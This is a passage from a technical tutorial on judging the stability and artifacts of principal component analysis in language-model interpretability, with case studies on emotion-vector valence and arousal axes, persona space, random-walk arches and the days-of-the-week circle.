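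2. Group neighbouring eigenvalues whose bars overlap, and check the grouping against a relative-gap threshold.
3. Draw whole documents with replacement, so that correlated tokens stay together, and rerun PCA. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. For each group, compute the principal angles between its span in the resample and its span in the full data.
5. Split the documents into two separate halves, run PCA on each, and compute the same angles between the halves.
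6. Report the angles for each group, and interpret a single axis only if it forms a group of its own.

In the worked example, the researcher would report that the first component and the plane spanned by the second and third components are each stable to about 5 degrees, and that the fourth component is stable to about 2 degrees. The researcher would not list the second and third axes separately.

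Step 5 matters because the bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population. The true gap between the second and third eigenvalues is 0.2, but the typical gap in a sample of 500 is about 0.65. Bootstrap resamples start from that wider gap, so their axes differ from the sample axis by only about 19 degrees, even though the sample axis could point almost anywhere in the plane. Comparing two separate halves avoids this problem, but it exaggerates the instability of the full sample because each half has only half the data.

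Comparing components one at a time is also unreliable because nearly tied components can swap order between resamples. If component 2 in one resample becomes component 3 in the next, the angle between the two resamples' component 2 is close to 90 degrees even when the axes have hardly moved. Matching each component to its closest counterpart and ignoring signs corrects for swaps, but it can make unrelated axes appear to agree. Within a plane, two pairs of perpendicular axes are never more than 45 degrees apart after matching, so even randomly oriented axes have an average matched cosine of 0.90. Principal angles between the groups' spans don't require matching.

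Some recent language-model research compares subspaces for this reason. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the Davis–Kahan theorem to justify comparing the span of the top k eigenvectors rather than the individual eigenvectors. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers language models towards a chosen language, scores the stability of its steering subspace as 1 minus the average sine of the principal angles between each bootstrap estimate and a reference subspace.

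An average like this can hide a failure in one direction. For a four-dimensional subspace with principal angles of 0, 0, 0 and 90 degrees, the score is 0.75, although one of the four directions has been lost. *Neural FOXP2* then blends the score with a measure of output stability, which makes an unstable direction even harder to notice. Listing all the angles, or at least the largest, is safer. When the spectrum decays smoothly, most of the angles for the top k components may be small while the last few are large, because the directions near the cut-off mix with those just below it.

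### When there are more dimensions than samples

The plane in the worked example is stable partly because the data has only four dimensions. Language model activations have thousands, and a covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred tokens is then so noisy that it can obscure real components.

Suppose that the data have p dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction except a few. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that a component with a larger variance shows up in the sample eigenvalues only if that variance exceeds

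1 + √(p/n).

Suppose the data have n samples, p dimensions and noise of variance 1. If a single component has variance λ below 1 + √(p/n), the largest sample eigenvalue settles at (1 + √(p/n))² as n and p grow in proportion, just as it would without the component. Above that threshold, the component produces a sample eigenvalue near λ(1 + (p/n)/(λ − 1)). Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved this for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Later work confirmed the conjecture and extended the result to p larger than n.

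The direction suffers as well as the eigenvalue. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the limiting squared cosine between the true and estimated leading directions. If ω is the component's variance above the noise (λ − 1 here) and c = p/n, it is

(ω² − c)/(ω² + cω),

or zero when ω² is below c. The estimate converges on the true direction only if p/n tends to zero, so a component can be well above the threshold and still have a large error.

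The components with eigenvalues 10, 5.0 and 4.8 are much harder to estimate in a space of 4,000 dimensions where every other eigenvalue is 1 and n is still 500. The ratio p/n is 8 and the threshold is 3.83, so all three eigenvalues exceed it. However, noise alone produces sample eigenvalues of up to 14.7, and the three real components appear at about 18.9, 15.0 and 14.9. On a plot, the second and third would be almost impossible to tell from the noise. The first sample component lies about 46 degrees from the true one. The next two lie more than 65 degrees from the true plane, so the plane that was stable to 5 degrees in four dimensions is now mostly noise.

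These formulas describe the limit of very large p and n. Finite samples have no perfectly sharp threshold, but *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2008) shows that a sample eigenvector can still lose its relation to the true one quite suddenly as the noise grows or the sample shrinks. A researcher can check for this sudden change by repeating the analysis on subsets of different sizes and plotting the principal angles against the number of tokens.

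The ordinary bootstrap is an unreliable test of whether principal components are separately determined. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, tested it on simulated data with 1,000 samples, setting every eigenvalue except the largest to 1. When the largest was also 1 and the data were Gaussian, the bootstrap overestimated the variance of the top sample eigenvalue by a factor of 4 at p/n = 0.1 and up to 60 at p/n = 0.5. For the gap between the first two eigenvalues, one common type of bootstrap confidence interval rarely contained the true value, and another was much too wide. The bootstrap worked only for a few large eigenvalues that were distinct and far from the rest.

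They attribute the failure to resampling, which repeats some rows and omits others. This gives the data a different geometry from a fresh sample, and in high dimensions the eigenvalues are sensitive to that geometry. Even in low dimensions, the bootstrap gives the wrong distribution for tied eigenvalues, though drawing much smaller subsamples can correct it. Statisticians have since designed bootstraps for high-dimensional eigenvalues. *Computationally tractable nonparametric bootstrap of high-dimensional sample covariance matrices* (2024) lists several, most of them for the largest eigenvalues.

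Comparing separate halves of the data is again more informative. Each half of the 4,000-dimensional example has 250 tokens, which raises the threshold to 5. The second and third components no longer exceed it, so the planes estimated from the two halves would be almost at right angles.

When each data point is a token, n is usually easy to raise by collecting more text. With 40,000 independent tokens, p/n falls to 0.1 and the plane of the second and third components lies about 10 degrees from the true plane. When each data point is a concept, as with the emotion vectors that some researchers extract from language models, n is the number of concepts, so more text doesn't raise it.

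## A worked case: valence and arousal axes in emotion vectors

Emotion vectors show how a short list of concepts limits what PCA can determine. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). In 2026, several research groups reported that the leading principal components of a language model's emotion vectors match these two ratings. The match between the first component and valence is robust. Arousal lies in the plane of the second and third components, but how well the second component alone matches it depends on the layer, the model and the list of emotions.

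### From stories to axes

*Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of the emotions.
2. The researchers recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the model as it read each story, and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward.
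3. They averaged these over all the stories for an emotion, then subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions.
4. They ran PCA on emotionally neutral dialogues, took enough components to explain half the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

In a second PCA, on the 171 cleaned vectors, the first component explained about 27% of the variance and the second about 14%. The researchers interpreted these components using human ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. The researchers also wrote that arousal occupied "a mix of the second and third PCs, depending on the layer", but did not quantify this.

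*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design, with 12 stories for each pairing of 100 topics and 171 emotions. The main analysis used layer 31 of 46.

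The results looked very similar. The first three components explained 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The first correlated at 0.72 with valence and the second at 0.67 with arousal, and neither correlated much with the other rating. When Hollowell shuffled the ratings among the emotions 5,000 times, no shuffle matched either correlation.

A shuffle test shows that the second component is related to arousal, but not that the data determine that component's direction. The gap of 1.8 percentage points between the second and third components is a reason to check whether the data do determine it.

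### One axis or a plane

Hollowell checked by correlating the arousal ratings with the second component (PC2) alone, and then with the best linear combination of PC2 and PC3.

| Layer | PC2 alone | Best combination of PC2 and PC3 | Approximate angle between PC2 and the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 55° |
| 31 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 27° |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 26° |

The angles are calculated from Hollowell's correlations. If scores on the two components are uncorrelated, the correlation with PC2 equals the best correlation multiplied by the cosine of the angle. PCA guarantees that the scores are uncorrelated over all 171 emotions but not over the 45 rated ones, so the angles are approximate.

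The best combination of components always correlates at least as well as any single component in it, so some improvement is automatic. With 45 emotions, adding a meaningless component to PC2 at layer 26 would raise the correlation from 0.41 to only about 0.43 on average, far less than the observed rise to 0.71. Adding PC1 as well contributes almost nothing.

Between layers 26 and 31, the correlation between arousal and the plane rises only from 0.71 to 0.75. A researcher who read only PC2 would conclude that the model's representation of arousal strengthens sharply over these layers, but most of that apparent change comes from PC2 turning towards a direction that was already there.

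The sign of the correlation also changes with depth. Under one fixed sign convention, PC2's correlation with arousal is −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It stays positive from layer 27 onward and peaks at 0.74 at layer 38. Hollowell ran PCA separately at each layer, so PC2 at layer 17 and PC2 at layer 26 may be quite different directions, which no sign convention can make comparable. The sign changes therefore don't mean that the model's representation of arousal reverses. Arousal's correlation with the whole plane is unsigned, so it avoids this problem.

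Rotation within this plane doesn't explain everything. Up to layer 26, the component that best matches arousal is always PC1 or PC3, so at some early layers arousal lies partly outside the PC2–PC3 plane. Hollowell also built emotion vectors from the model's static token embeddings, which it looks up before any layer runs. PC1 of those vectors correlated at 0.48 with valence, but PC2 correlated at only 0.18 with arousal, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build arousal in its layers. This may be right, but the 0.18 again measures PC2 alone, and the correlation with the whole plane would be a better test.

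### Why Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated

Besides the general tests for a successful replication, Hollowell required each axis to be stable across layers and across emotion lists of different sizes. Valence met this requirement. Arousal was unstable across layers, for the reasons above, and across list sizes. When Hollowell refitted PCA using only the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer fell on the second component.

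This also explains an apparent conflict with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which found that PC1 alone captured valence, with a correlation of 0.89, but arousal was spread over several later components. That study used 27 emotions. Hollowell drew random subsets of 27 from the list of 171 and refitted PCA on each. Arousal moved off PC2 in two-thirds of them, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. With a supervised fit over several components, the two studies agree closely on arousal, with correlations of 0.87 in the 2026 paper and 0.89 in Hollowell's analysis.

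Hollowell's verdict on the claim that PC2 is an arousal axis is reasonable. The claim that arousal is linearly readable from the plane of PC2 and PC3 is better supported, at least from layer 26 to layer 40, but Hollowell was not assessing that claim.

### The verdict depends on what is resampled

An error bar describes how much a result would change if some part of the data were different, and here the conclusion depends on which part is varied. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell (2026) resampled the 1,200 stories for each emotion 1,000 times and recomputed the vectors. In the 27B base model, PC2's share of the variance had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. The gap between PC2 and PC3 is about 30 times as large, so the two components are easy to tell apart by this measure.

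However, PCA ran on 171 vectors, not on 205,200 stories. With n = 171, North's rule gives 13.4 ± 1.4 for PC2 and 11.6 ± 1.3 for PC3, so their error bars overlap. PC1, at 26.7 ± 2.9, is well clear of both. The angle formula for sampling noise gives a typical rotation of about 31 degrees between PC2 and PC3, which is near the limit of where the formula applies. Between PC1 and either of the others, it gives 5 or 6 degrees. Reducing the 31 degrees to 10 would require about 1,600 emotions.

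These figures are calculated from the published variance shares, and Hollowell does not report them. North's rule assumes a random sample, but the 171 emotions are a chosen list, so the 1.4 points are best read as a rough estimate of how much PC2's share would change if someone compiled another list of the same kind and length. The estimate is probably too low because the list contains many near-synonyms. For example, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, so they hardly count as two independent observations.

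Hollowell's own resampling of emotions supports the same conclusion. In the follow-up, PCA on only the 45 rated emotions put arousal on PC3 in all six models. Hollowell then resampled those emotions with replacement 1,000 times and refitted the components each time. Arousal landed on PC2 in 25% to 36% of draws, depending on the model.

Each draw used the same emotions for all six models. In 59% of draws, arousal fell on PC2 in none of the models, and in 22% it fell on PC2 in all six. If the models' outcomes were independent, arousal would fall on PC2 in all six in fewer than 1% of draws. Which component looks like arousal therefore depends more on the list of emotions than on the model.

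| What changes between draws | New axes each time? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Yes | PC2's share varies by 0.06 points |
| The 45 rated emotions | No | 95% interval for the arousal correlation: 0.48 to 0.80 |
| The 45 rated emotions | Yes | Arousal on PC2 in 25% to 36% of draws |
| Random subsets of 27 emotions | Yes | Arousal on PC2 in about a third of subsets |
| All 171 emotions, by North's rule | Yes, in effect | PC2's share varies by about 1.4 points |

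The second row comes from the original replication. Its interval accounts for the uncertainty from having only 45 rated emotions, but it treats the axes as known. A researcher who reported this row alone would therefore leave out uncertainty about the axes, which is the main source of uncertainty here.

Which row is relevant depends on the claim. For a claim about only these 171 words, the story-level error is the relevant one, and PC2 is well determined as a summary of their vectors. A claim about how a model organises emotion in general has to hold for other word lists. It should also hold for other corpora, which redrawing stories from the same corpus cannot test. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), which Hollowell cites, found peak arousal correlations of 0.17 to 0.21 with one set of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another.

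The problem is worse when the list of emotions is very short. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) ran PCA on vectors for just six emotions, in 21 combinations of model and data source. PC1 correlated above 0.8 with human valence ratings in 14 of the 21, while PC2 did so with arousal in only four. Two unrelated sets of six numbers correlate at more than 0.8, positively or negatively, about once in 18 tries. The valence result is well above that rate, but four out of 21 is weak evidence for or against an arousal axis.

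### Six models with nearly the same geometry

Hollowell's follow-up covered Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Hollowell ran the same stories through all six models and analysed each model at about two-thirds of its depth. PC1's correlation with valence stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, while PC2's correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67.

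Yet the plane of PC1 and PC2 seemed almost identical across models. Hollowell represented each emotion by its coordinates on the two components, then used Procrustes alignment to rotate one model's 171 points onto another's. In nine comparisons, the best-fitting rotation never exceeded 2.2 degrees.

In the paper's discussion section, Hollowell considers how the plane can be so stable when the arousal axis varies so much. Hollowell notes that valence carries at least twice as much variance as arousal and is already present in the token embeddings, while arousal gets nearly all its strength from the model's layers. Hollowell suggests that valence may depend on vocabulary and arousal on situation, but adds that the tests cannot settle this. These points may explain why arousal is the weaker axis, but not how its correlation can nearly double between models whose planes align to within 2.2 degrees.

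The best combination of PC2 and PC3, reported in an appendix, correlates with arousal at 0.725 to 0.750 in all six models, so the plane of PC2 and PC3 holds about the same amount of arousal information in each. The models differ in how much of that information falls on PC2. In the base models, adding PC3 to PC2 raises the correlation by 0.225 at 2B, 0.149 at 9B and 0.078 at 27B.

The 2.2-degree figure cannot reflect this, because it measures rotation only within the plane of PC1 and PC2. Suppose two models were identical except that the second axis of one had turned 20 degrees towards the third. The best rotation within the PC1–PC2 plane would still be zero, and only the mismatch left after alignment would show the difference. With the 27B model's variance shares, that mismatch would be about 0.035, where 0 is a perfect match. Hollowell reports mismatches between 0.005 and 0.049. The arousal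 correlations imply a turn of about 20 degrees between the 2B and 27B base models, so the reported mismatches fit this explanation, though other differences between the models could produce a mismatch of the same size.

The same problem affects a possible finding that larger models represent arousal better. PC2's correlation with arousal rises by 0.168 between the 2B and 27B base models, but the size of the rise depends on how the 2B model's layer number is rounded, since two-thirds of its 26 layers is 17.33. The correlation is 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18, and using layer 18 shrinks the rise with scale to 0.012. If the PC2–PC3 plane held as much arousal at layer 18 as at layer 17, a rotation of about 21 degrees would account for the whole difference between the two layers. Hollowell treats the rise with scale as a lead rather than a finding, and proposes measuring arousal in a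 small subspace over a range of layers.

### Maps between models and a word-count baseline

Hollowell also compared the models without choosing any axes. For each pair of models, Hollowell used four-fifths of the emotions to fit a single rotation and rescaling from one model's emotion vectors to the other's, then used this map to predict the vectors of the remaining emotions. From the 2B base model to the 27B base model, every predicted vector was closer to the actual vector for its emotion than to any of the other 170, with a median cosine similarity of 0.97. Across all 15 pairs, only one predicted vector was closer to a different emotion's vector.

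This shared arrangement involves much more than valence and arousal. After Hollowell removed the PC1–PC2 plane from both models, 96.5% of the held-out emotions still landed nearest their own vectors. Keeping only the first ten components of the source model lowered the rate to 74%, and keeping 40 gave 99%. The agreement therefore depends on dozens of dimensions, most of them unnamed.

All six models were given the same stories, so this result may reflect the stories rather than shared concepts of emotion. Hollowell therefore split the 100 topics into two halves and built the source vectors from one half and the target vectors from the other. The maps between models still found the right emotion 87% to 92% of the time. A baseline with no language model or fitted map, which represented each emotion by counting the words in its stories, scored 88% on the same split, whether or not the emotion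 words were included.

Word counts alone can therefore produce most of the agreement. The models may not rely on word counts, but a geometry that is stable across models could still reflect the vocabulary of the stories, which is the same for every model. Maps fitted on vectors from the static token embeddings also placed every held-out emotion correctly, so much of the shared arrangement exists before any layer has run.

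### The leading component of persona space

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to study the characters a model can play. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to act out 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and generated 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged the activations for each role. Some roles yielded two vectors, one for full role-play and one for responses in which the model still identified as an AI, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

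In all three models, PC1 ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default assistant persona lay almost at the end of PC1, within 3% of the range of the roles, but nearer the middle of the next nine components. Role scores on PC1 correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Correlations were lower for the later components. For PC2 the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them, and for PC3 it was only 0.56 even between Qwen and Llama.

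This is strong evidence that PC1 reflects something the three models share, but the caution about shared material applies here too because all three answered the same prompts. It is less informative about the eigengap between PC1 and PC2. Lu and colleagues plot the spectrum and report that reaching 70% of the variance takes 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, but those counts do not give the gap. With around 400 vectors, PC1's variance would have to exceed PC2's by about a third for their two-standard-error bars not to overlap, and by more if the two vectors from each role are similar. Their evidence for stability comes from comparing models, not from redrawing the list of roles.

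Lu and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B on the same responses. They describe the first three components as nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. These correspond to angles of 22, 30 and 34 degrees. Some of that difference could be rotation among the three components, and the principal angles between the two spans would show how much.

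The study's main conclusions do not depend on the answer, because Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the full role-play vectors, rather than as PC1. A difference between two means has no rotational ambiguity, and its direction does not depend on how close the eigenvalues are. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the two directions are clearly related but may be as much as 45 degrees apart.

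They recommend the difference of means because PC1 may not have the same meaning in every model. In their tests of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default assistant did not lie at one end of PC1, and steering along PC1 gave ambiguous results. A researcher could define an arousal axis in the same way, by subtracting the mean vector of low-arousal emotions from that of high-arousal ones, and then test it on emotions left out of both means. The axis would still depend on the list of emotions, but not on which of two nearly equal components PCA ranked second.

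## Patterns that PCA produces from data without the apparent structure

Stability checks show whether the data determine a component, but a stable component can still have a misleading shape. Data that vary smoothly along a line, across a map or around a ring produce wave-shaped components, which appear in every resample because each resample varies in the same smooth way. Differences in the lengths of activation vectors can also produce one dominant component. Researchers can easily mistake either pattern for a discovery about the network.

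### Why smooth data give waves

Let the rows of X be activations in some order, such as successive tokens, training checkpoints or calendar months. The matrix XX' holds the dot product of every pair of rows. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as X'X, and its eigenvectors are the rows' scores on the principal components, up to scale. The dot products between rows therefore determine every plot of one component against another.

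Suppose that similarity depends only on how far apart two rows are. XX' is then constant along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix. If the order also wraps around, as the months do, each row of the matrix is a copy of the row above shifted by one place, and the matrix is circulant. Let c_d be the similarity of two items d places apart on a ring of n items. Multiplying the matrix by a wave with k cycles, cos(2πkj/n) at position j, gives at position i

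Σ c_d cos(2πk(i + d)/n) = cos(2πki/n) · Σ c_d cos(2πkd/n),

where both sums run over d. The sine terms cancel because an item is equally similar to the items d places ahead and d places behind. The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector whatever the values of c. The sine wave with k cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the data fix the plane of the pair but not the axes within it.

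For example, suppose seven items sit on a ring and the only input to PCA is a rule that nearby items are more alike. Each item has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, 0.2 with items two places away and 0.1 with items three places away. After centring, the eigenvalues are 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30, each occurring twice. The first pair holds 62% of the variance, and plotting its two components against each other puts the items on a perfect circle in the right order.

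On an open line, the leading eigenvectors are still close to waves. The first component typically makes half a cycle, from high at one end to low at the other. The second makes a full cycle, so it is high at both ends and low in the middle. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which statisticians call an arch or horseshoe. A researcher might name the second component "extreme versus moderate", although the ordering alone produces it.

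The same mathematics accounts for several shapes in language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words for times and places, such as months, years and US states, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assumed that how often two such words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on their distance in time or space. They proved that word embeddings trained on such text vary as waves along each principal component. Months then form a closed loop and historical years an open curve, with later components adding ripples. Both predictions held for word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and for the internal activations of language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one that gives a spherical arrangement of the embeddings for objects in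 the night sky.

These shapes reflect a real ring-like pattern in text about months, but they don't show that a network has learned to calculate with a circle. Their robustness doesn't show this either. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months (leaving out "May") still formed a circle in the correct order, because other words that depend on the season, such as "ski" and "beach", supply the missing information.

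### The random walk

A random walk has even less structure than the calendar. Each position is the previous one plus an independent random step, so the walk has no cycles or predetermined turning points. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA produces from such a walk.

When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to each other. The squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them. Before centring, the inverse of the similarity matrix has 2 along its diagonal and −1 on either side, apart from one corner entry. This is almost a Toeplitz matrix, and for a long walk its eigenvectors are cosines with eigenvalues 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). Inverting the matrix inverts the eigenvalues, so the variance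 along component k is proportional to

1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²).

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components hold 61%, 15% and 7%. Plotted on the first two, which together hold 76%, the walk follows a smooth arch. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched the predicted curves. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite covariance, provided the steps spread over enough dimensions.

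Researchers ran PCA on a network's parameters over the course of training and found that two components held most of the variance. A random walk through thousands of dimensions produces the same pattern, so this result alone doesn't show that training takes place almost within a plane. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein later trained a linear model and a large image classifier, and found that the variance was distributed much as in a random walk with drift.

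The usual checks can miss the problem. The walk's first component has four times the variance of its second, so the eigengap looks ample. A second, independent walk gives nearly the same arch, which would look like a replicated finding to anyone who compared only the shapes of the curves. Comparing the components' directions would show that they are unrelated. Formal rules for counting components fail too. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) studied economic series that drift over time and share no common factors. A few principal components explained nearly all the variation, and standard information criteria wrongly indicated a few factors.

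Waves can also appear without drift. Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that smoothness alone can produce oscillating components from data that do not oscillate, and that ordinary cross-validation does not detect them. Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, that small shifts in timing have a similar effect.

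*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the reason for the effect of shifts. Suppose that every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i carries it with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz'(t),

where z' is the rate of change of z. Without the shifts, one component would describe the whole population. With them, PCA finds a second component shaped like z', which rises and then falls below zero, even though no neuron carries a second signal.

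### Genetic maps and rotating neural activity

*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post about loops in PCA plots, connects the training trajectories to an older case in genetics. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves on their maps as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens tested this interpretation in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008). They simulated populations that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours, at a constant rate and with no large expansions. PCA of the simulated genes gave similar gradients and waves. The maps are therefore weak evidence for particular migrations, though those migrations may still have happened.

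A dispute in neuroscience is harder to settle. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues argued that neurons in the motor cortex, which controls movement, act together as a dynamical system whose present state drives the next. They reduced recordings from monkeys to six principal components and applied jPCA, a method for finding planes in which activity rotates. As the monkeys reached for targets, the activity rotated in the same direction across 108 kinds of movement.

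Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed these data and proposed a simpler explanation for the rotations. They sorted the 218 neurons by the time of their peak firing and found roughly the same order for every movement. If one neuron peaks shortly after another, plotting their activity against each other traces a loop, as with a sine and a cosine. To test whether this order was enough to produce rotations, they simulated neurons with bell-shaped responses of random height, each peaking one millisecond after the one before. jPCA found rotations in the simulated data if the wave of activity started at different times for different movements, but found none when all the neurons peaked together.

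The simulated data in this work contained a consistent firing order, and the rotations disappeared without it, so Dyer and Kording overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that jPCA finds rotations where none exist. The disagreement is over whether "rotational dynamics" explains anything beyond the neurons firing in a consistent order.

In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Elsayed and Cunningham had already tested another simple explanation, that the rotations follow from smoothness and correlations in the data. They generated surrogate datasets, artificial data that matched the real recordings' means and their covariances across times, across neurons and across movements, but were otherwise as random as possible. A rotation fitted the real motor-cortex recordings better than it fitted the surrogates, so these properties are not enough to explain the finding.

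This result doesn't refute Lebedev and colleagues. A firing order links particular neurons to particular times, and the separate covariances across neurons and across times do not preserve that link. A consistent order could therefore score higher than the surrogates without any further dynamics. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* develops the idea by attributing the rotations to waves of activity. Both accounts predict rotation in the same direction for every movement, so observing it doesn't distinguish between them.

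### A component that measures vector length

PCA can also mislead when the data have no order. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, had Google's Gemma 3 4B classify 85 short statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, then ran PCA on the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. At layer 12, the first component held 92.2% of the variance, which might look like a dominant axis of coherence. But its scores correlated at 0.99995 with the lengths of the activation vectors. After Lee scaled every vector to length 1, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

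A single component can dominate PCA when the vectors point in similar directions but differ in length. Suppose the lengths average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and each vector points about 5 degrees away from a shared direction. The variance along the shared direction is then about 900, while the variance in all other directions combined is about 83, so one component holds more than 90% of the total. Subtracting the mean does not help, because it shifts every point by the same amount and leaves the variances unchanged.

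The length of an activation is a real property of the network, so this component is not noise, but naming it after the statements' content would be a mistake. Information about content can remain in the low-variance directions. At the same layer, a linear classifier told coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, where chance is 0.50. Checking for correlation with vector length is also useful for sparse autoencoders, since several of the features that Lee selected as possible markers of a category also tracked length, with correlations as strong as 0.91. Normalising every vector is not always right, because length may itself carry information that the network uses. Reporting the results with and without normalisation is safer.

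### The days-of-the-week circle

The best-known circle in a language model has passed tests that a plotting artifact would fail. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and ran PCA on each result. In one cluster, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order on the second and third components, while the first component tracked overall intensity.

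They first tested whether the plane was really two simpler features side by side, using two scores.

- The separability index rotates the axes through every angle and records the lowest mutual information (statistical dependence) between the two coordinates. A value near zero suggests two independent features.
- The mixture index finds the direction and offset for which the largest share of points falls in a narrow band around zero. A high value suggests features that are not active together.

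Both scores are calculated by searching over all orientations, so neither depends on the axes that PCA returns. On a combined ranking of 1,000 clusters, the cluster for days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. This is good evidence that the days do not split into two separate features. But an artificial ring of seven points would also score well, so the scores cannot show that the network uses the circle.

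Interventions gave stronger evidence. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They found a circle within the first five principal components of the activations for the starting day. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the entire layer. They also placed the activation at many points on, inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

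The circle also held up when they found it by a different method. At layer 8 of Mistral, they repeated the intervention using the sparse autoencoder's plane, which they had identified without these questions. On average, this left the original answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) 2.01 below the new target answer's. The plane fitted to the questions gave a difference of 2.58. When they applied each layer-8 plane at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

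These experiments show that the plane carries the starting day to later parts of the network, but not that the network calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the circle too, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. The circle for the answer became reliably detectable only at layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

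Later work also weakened the claim that the circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

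Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and they do not call the circle spurious. The days are still in calendar order and the plane still has a causal role, but the points between the days have no clear meaning.

### Building a matched null

A null model for a PCA finding should keep the ordinary properties of the data that might produce the pattern, but remove the structure the researcher claims to have found. The following procedure works for most such findings.

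1. State the claim as a number, such as the share of variance in two components, the evenness of a circle or the correlation with a label.
2. Decide what to preserve. Candidates include the eigenvalue spectrum, the smoothness along an ordering and the lengths of the vectors.
3. Generate several hundred surrogate datasets with those properties.
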